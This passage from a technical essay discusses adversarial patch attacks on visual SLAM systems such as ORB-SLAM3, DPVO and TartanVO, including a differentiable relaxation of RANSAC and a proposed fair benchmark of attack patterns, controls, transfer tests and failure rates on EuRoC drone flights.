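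The usual remedy is to run the real system forwards and use a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. ORB's bit comparisons allow this, as an approximation with a steep curve shows. RANSAC needs a different trick, because it picks the motion with the most votes, and an extra vote for the runner-up changes nothing until the runner-up wins. Brachmann and colleagues (2017), in *DSAC*, made this choice differentiable so that they could train networks through it. Their method chooses among the candidate motions at random, with higher probability for better ones. In a simple version, a motion $h_j$ with $n_j$ votes and error $\ell(h_j)$ contributes to the expected error

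$$L = \sum_j \frac{e^{\alpha n_j}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha n_k}}\;\ell(h_j)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the choice favours the leader. In the textured room from the earlier example, the true motion has 700 votes and the false one 300. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the false motion has a probability of 1.80%, and one more vote raises it to 1.82%. The real RANSAC would still choose the true motion, but the attacker can now see that the change helped. The vote itself is also a yes-or-no decision, so the attacker would replace it with a count that rises gradually as a match's error falls.

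An adaptive attack on ORB-SLAM3 would combine such approximations and include the system's defences in its objective, which would reward a larger path error and penalise any false match that would fail the chi-square test. It would also average over several viewpoints and random samples, then check every result on the unmodified program. None of the studies in the table tried this. It might not work well, because each approximation adds an error and a whole flight chains many approximations together, but the result would still be more informative than a PGD attack that fails to start.

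One check for a weak attack is whether it does less damage when its noise limit is raised. An attacker who may change each pixel by 13 grey levels may also change it by one, so a higher limit can't make the worst case milder. Some of the erratic GCN-SLAM results fail this check. The system lost most of one recording under the faintest noise but none of it under noise ten times as strong. Unless the first result was chance, the stronger noise was far from the worst its limit allowed.

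### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would start by running every system on the same flights. EuRoC's drone recordings are suitable because they include inertial data, and SLAM Adversarial Lab already supports them. Its disturbance modules receive each image with its depth map, so a researcher could write a module that draws a flat patch on a wall as the camera would see it. Flights should last at least ten seconds to give slow errors time to grow.

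ORB-SLAM3, DPVO and TartanVO would cover the range from explicit geometry to a network without a back end. GCN-SLAM would be useful as a fourth system because it shares its back end with ORB-SLAM2. All of them should use the same camera images without depth. (GCN-SLAM would need some adaptation, since its published tests used a depth camera.) Each system would then face these conditions on the same area of the same wall:

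| What is on the wall | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | Clean error |
| An ordinary advertisement | The effect of any added texture |
| The attack pattern, scrambled | The effect of its colours and contrast |
| A pattern optimised on this system | The worst case the attacker found |
| Patterns optimised on each of the other systems | Transfer |

The advertisement is the control that the poster study lacked. The transfer tests should run in both directions, because Pao and colleagues tried patterns made for SuperPoint on SIFT but not the reverse. If patterns made for ORB-SLAM3 and patterns made for DPVO did equal harm to the other system, the two systems would probably share a weakness, such as difficulty with repeated texture. If patterns transferred in only one direction, the system that resisted patterns made for the other would have an advantage against an attacker who doesn't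 know which system is in use.

Equal effort is harder to define than equal area. The universal patch against TartanVO took 100 steps over 80 flights. With ten-second flights and a system that runs in real time, the same procedure takes about 22 hours. An attacker without gradients has to estimate the best direction by trial and error. If that takes 100 runs of each flight per step, the attack needs about three months. With the same number of runs for both attackers, ORB-SLAM3 would look safer because it provides no gradients. A better rule is to continue each attack until more work no longer increases the error, try several methods on each system, and report the most damaging result.

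The patch area should be the same for all systems, but testing only one size could favour one of them by accident. The halving search from SLAM Adversarial Lab could instead find the size at which each system fails. Searching from 0 to 30% of the image with a tolerance of two percentage points takes six trials per system, each with a newly optimised patch. The search assumes that a larger patch always does more damage, which is plausible because an attacker can leave part of a large patch plain. However, the optimisation can miss the best pattern, so a few sizes on either side of the boundary also need checking.

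Researchers should test each condition with and without the inertial sensor. ORB-SLAM3 has an inertial mode, but DPVO and TartanVO use only images. For an equal comparison, researchers could pass every system's motion estimates to the same filter, which combines them with the accelerometer and gyroscope readings, and run ORB-SLAM3's own inertial mode as an additional test. The attacks should include both a sudden false motion and one that grows slowly enough to be mistaken for sensor bias.

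A flight should count as failed if the position error exceeds a fixed limit, such as 1.5 metres, or if the system loses track, and the two kinds of failure should be reported separately. Distinguishing a failure rate of 20% from one of 40% takes about 80 flights per condition at the usual statistical standards. At that number, testing four systems on seven patterns (the bare wall, the advertisement, a scrambled pattern and four optimised ones) with two sensor settings would take 4,480 flights, or about 12 hours of video. Almost all the effort would go into optimising the patterns.
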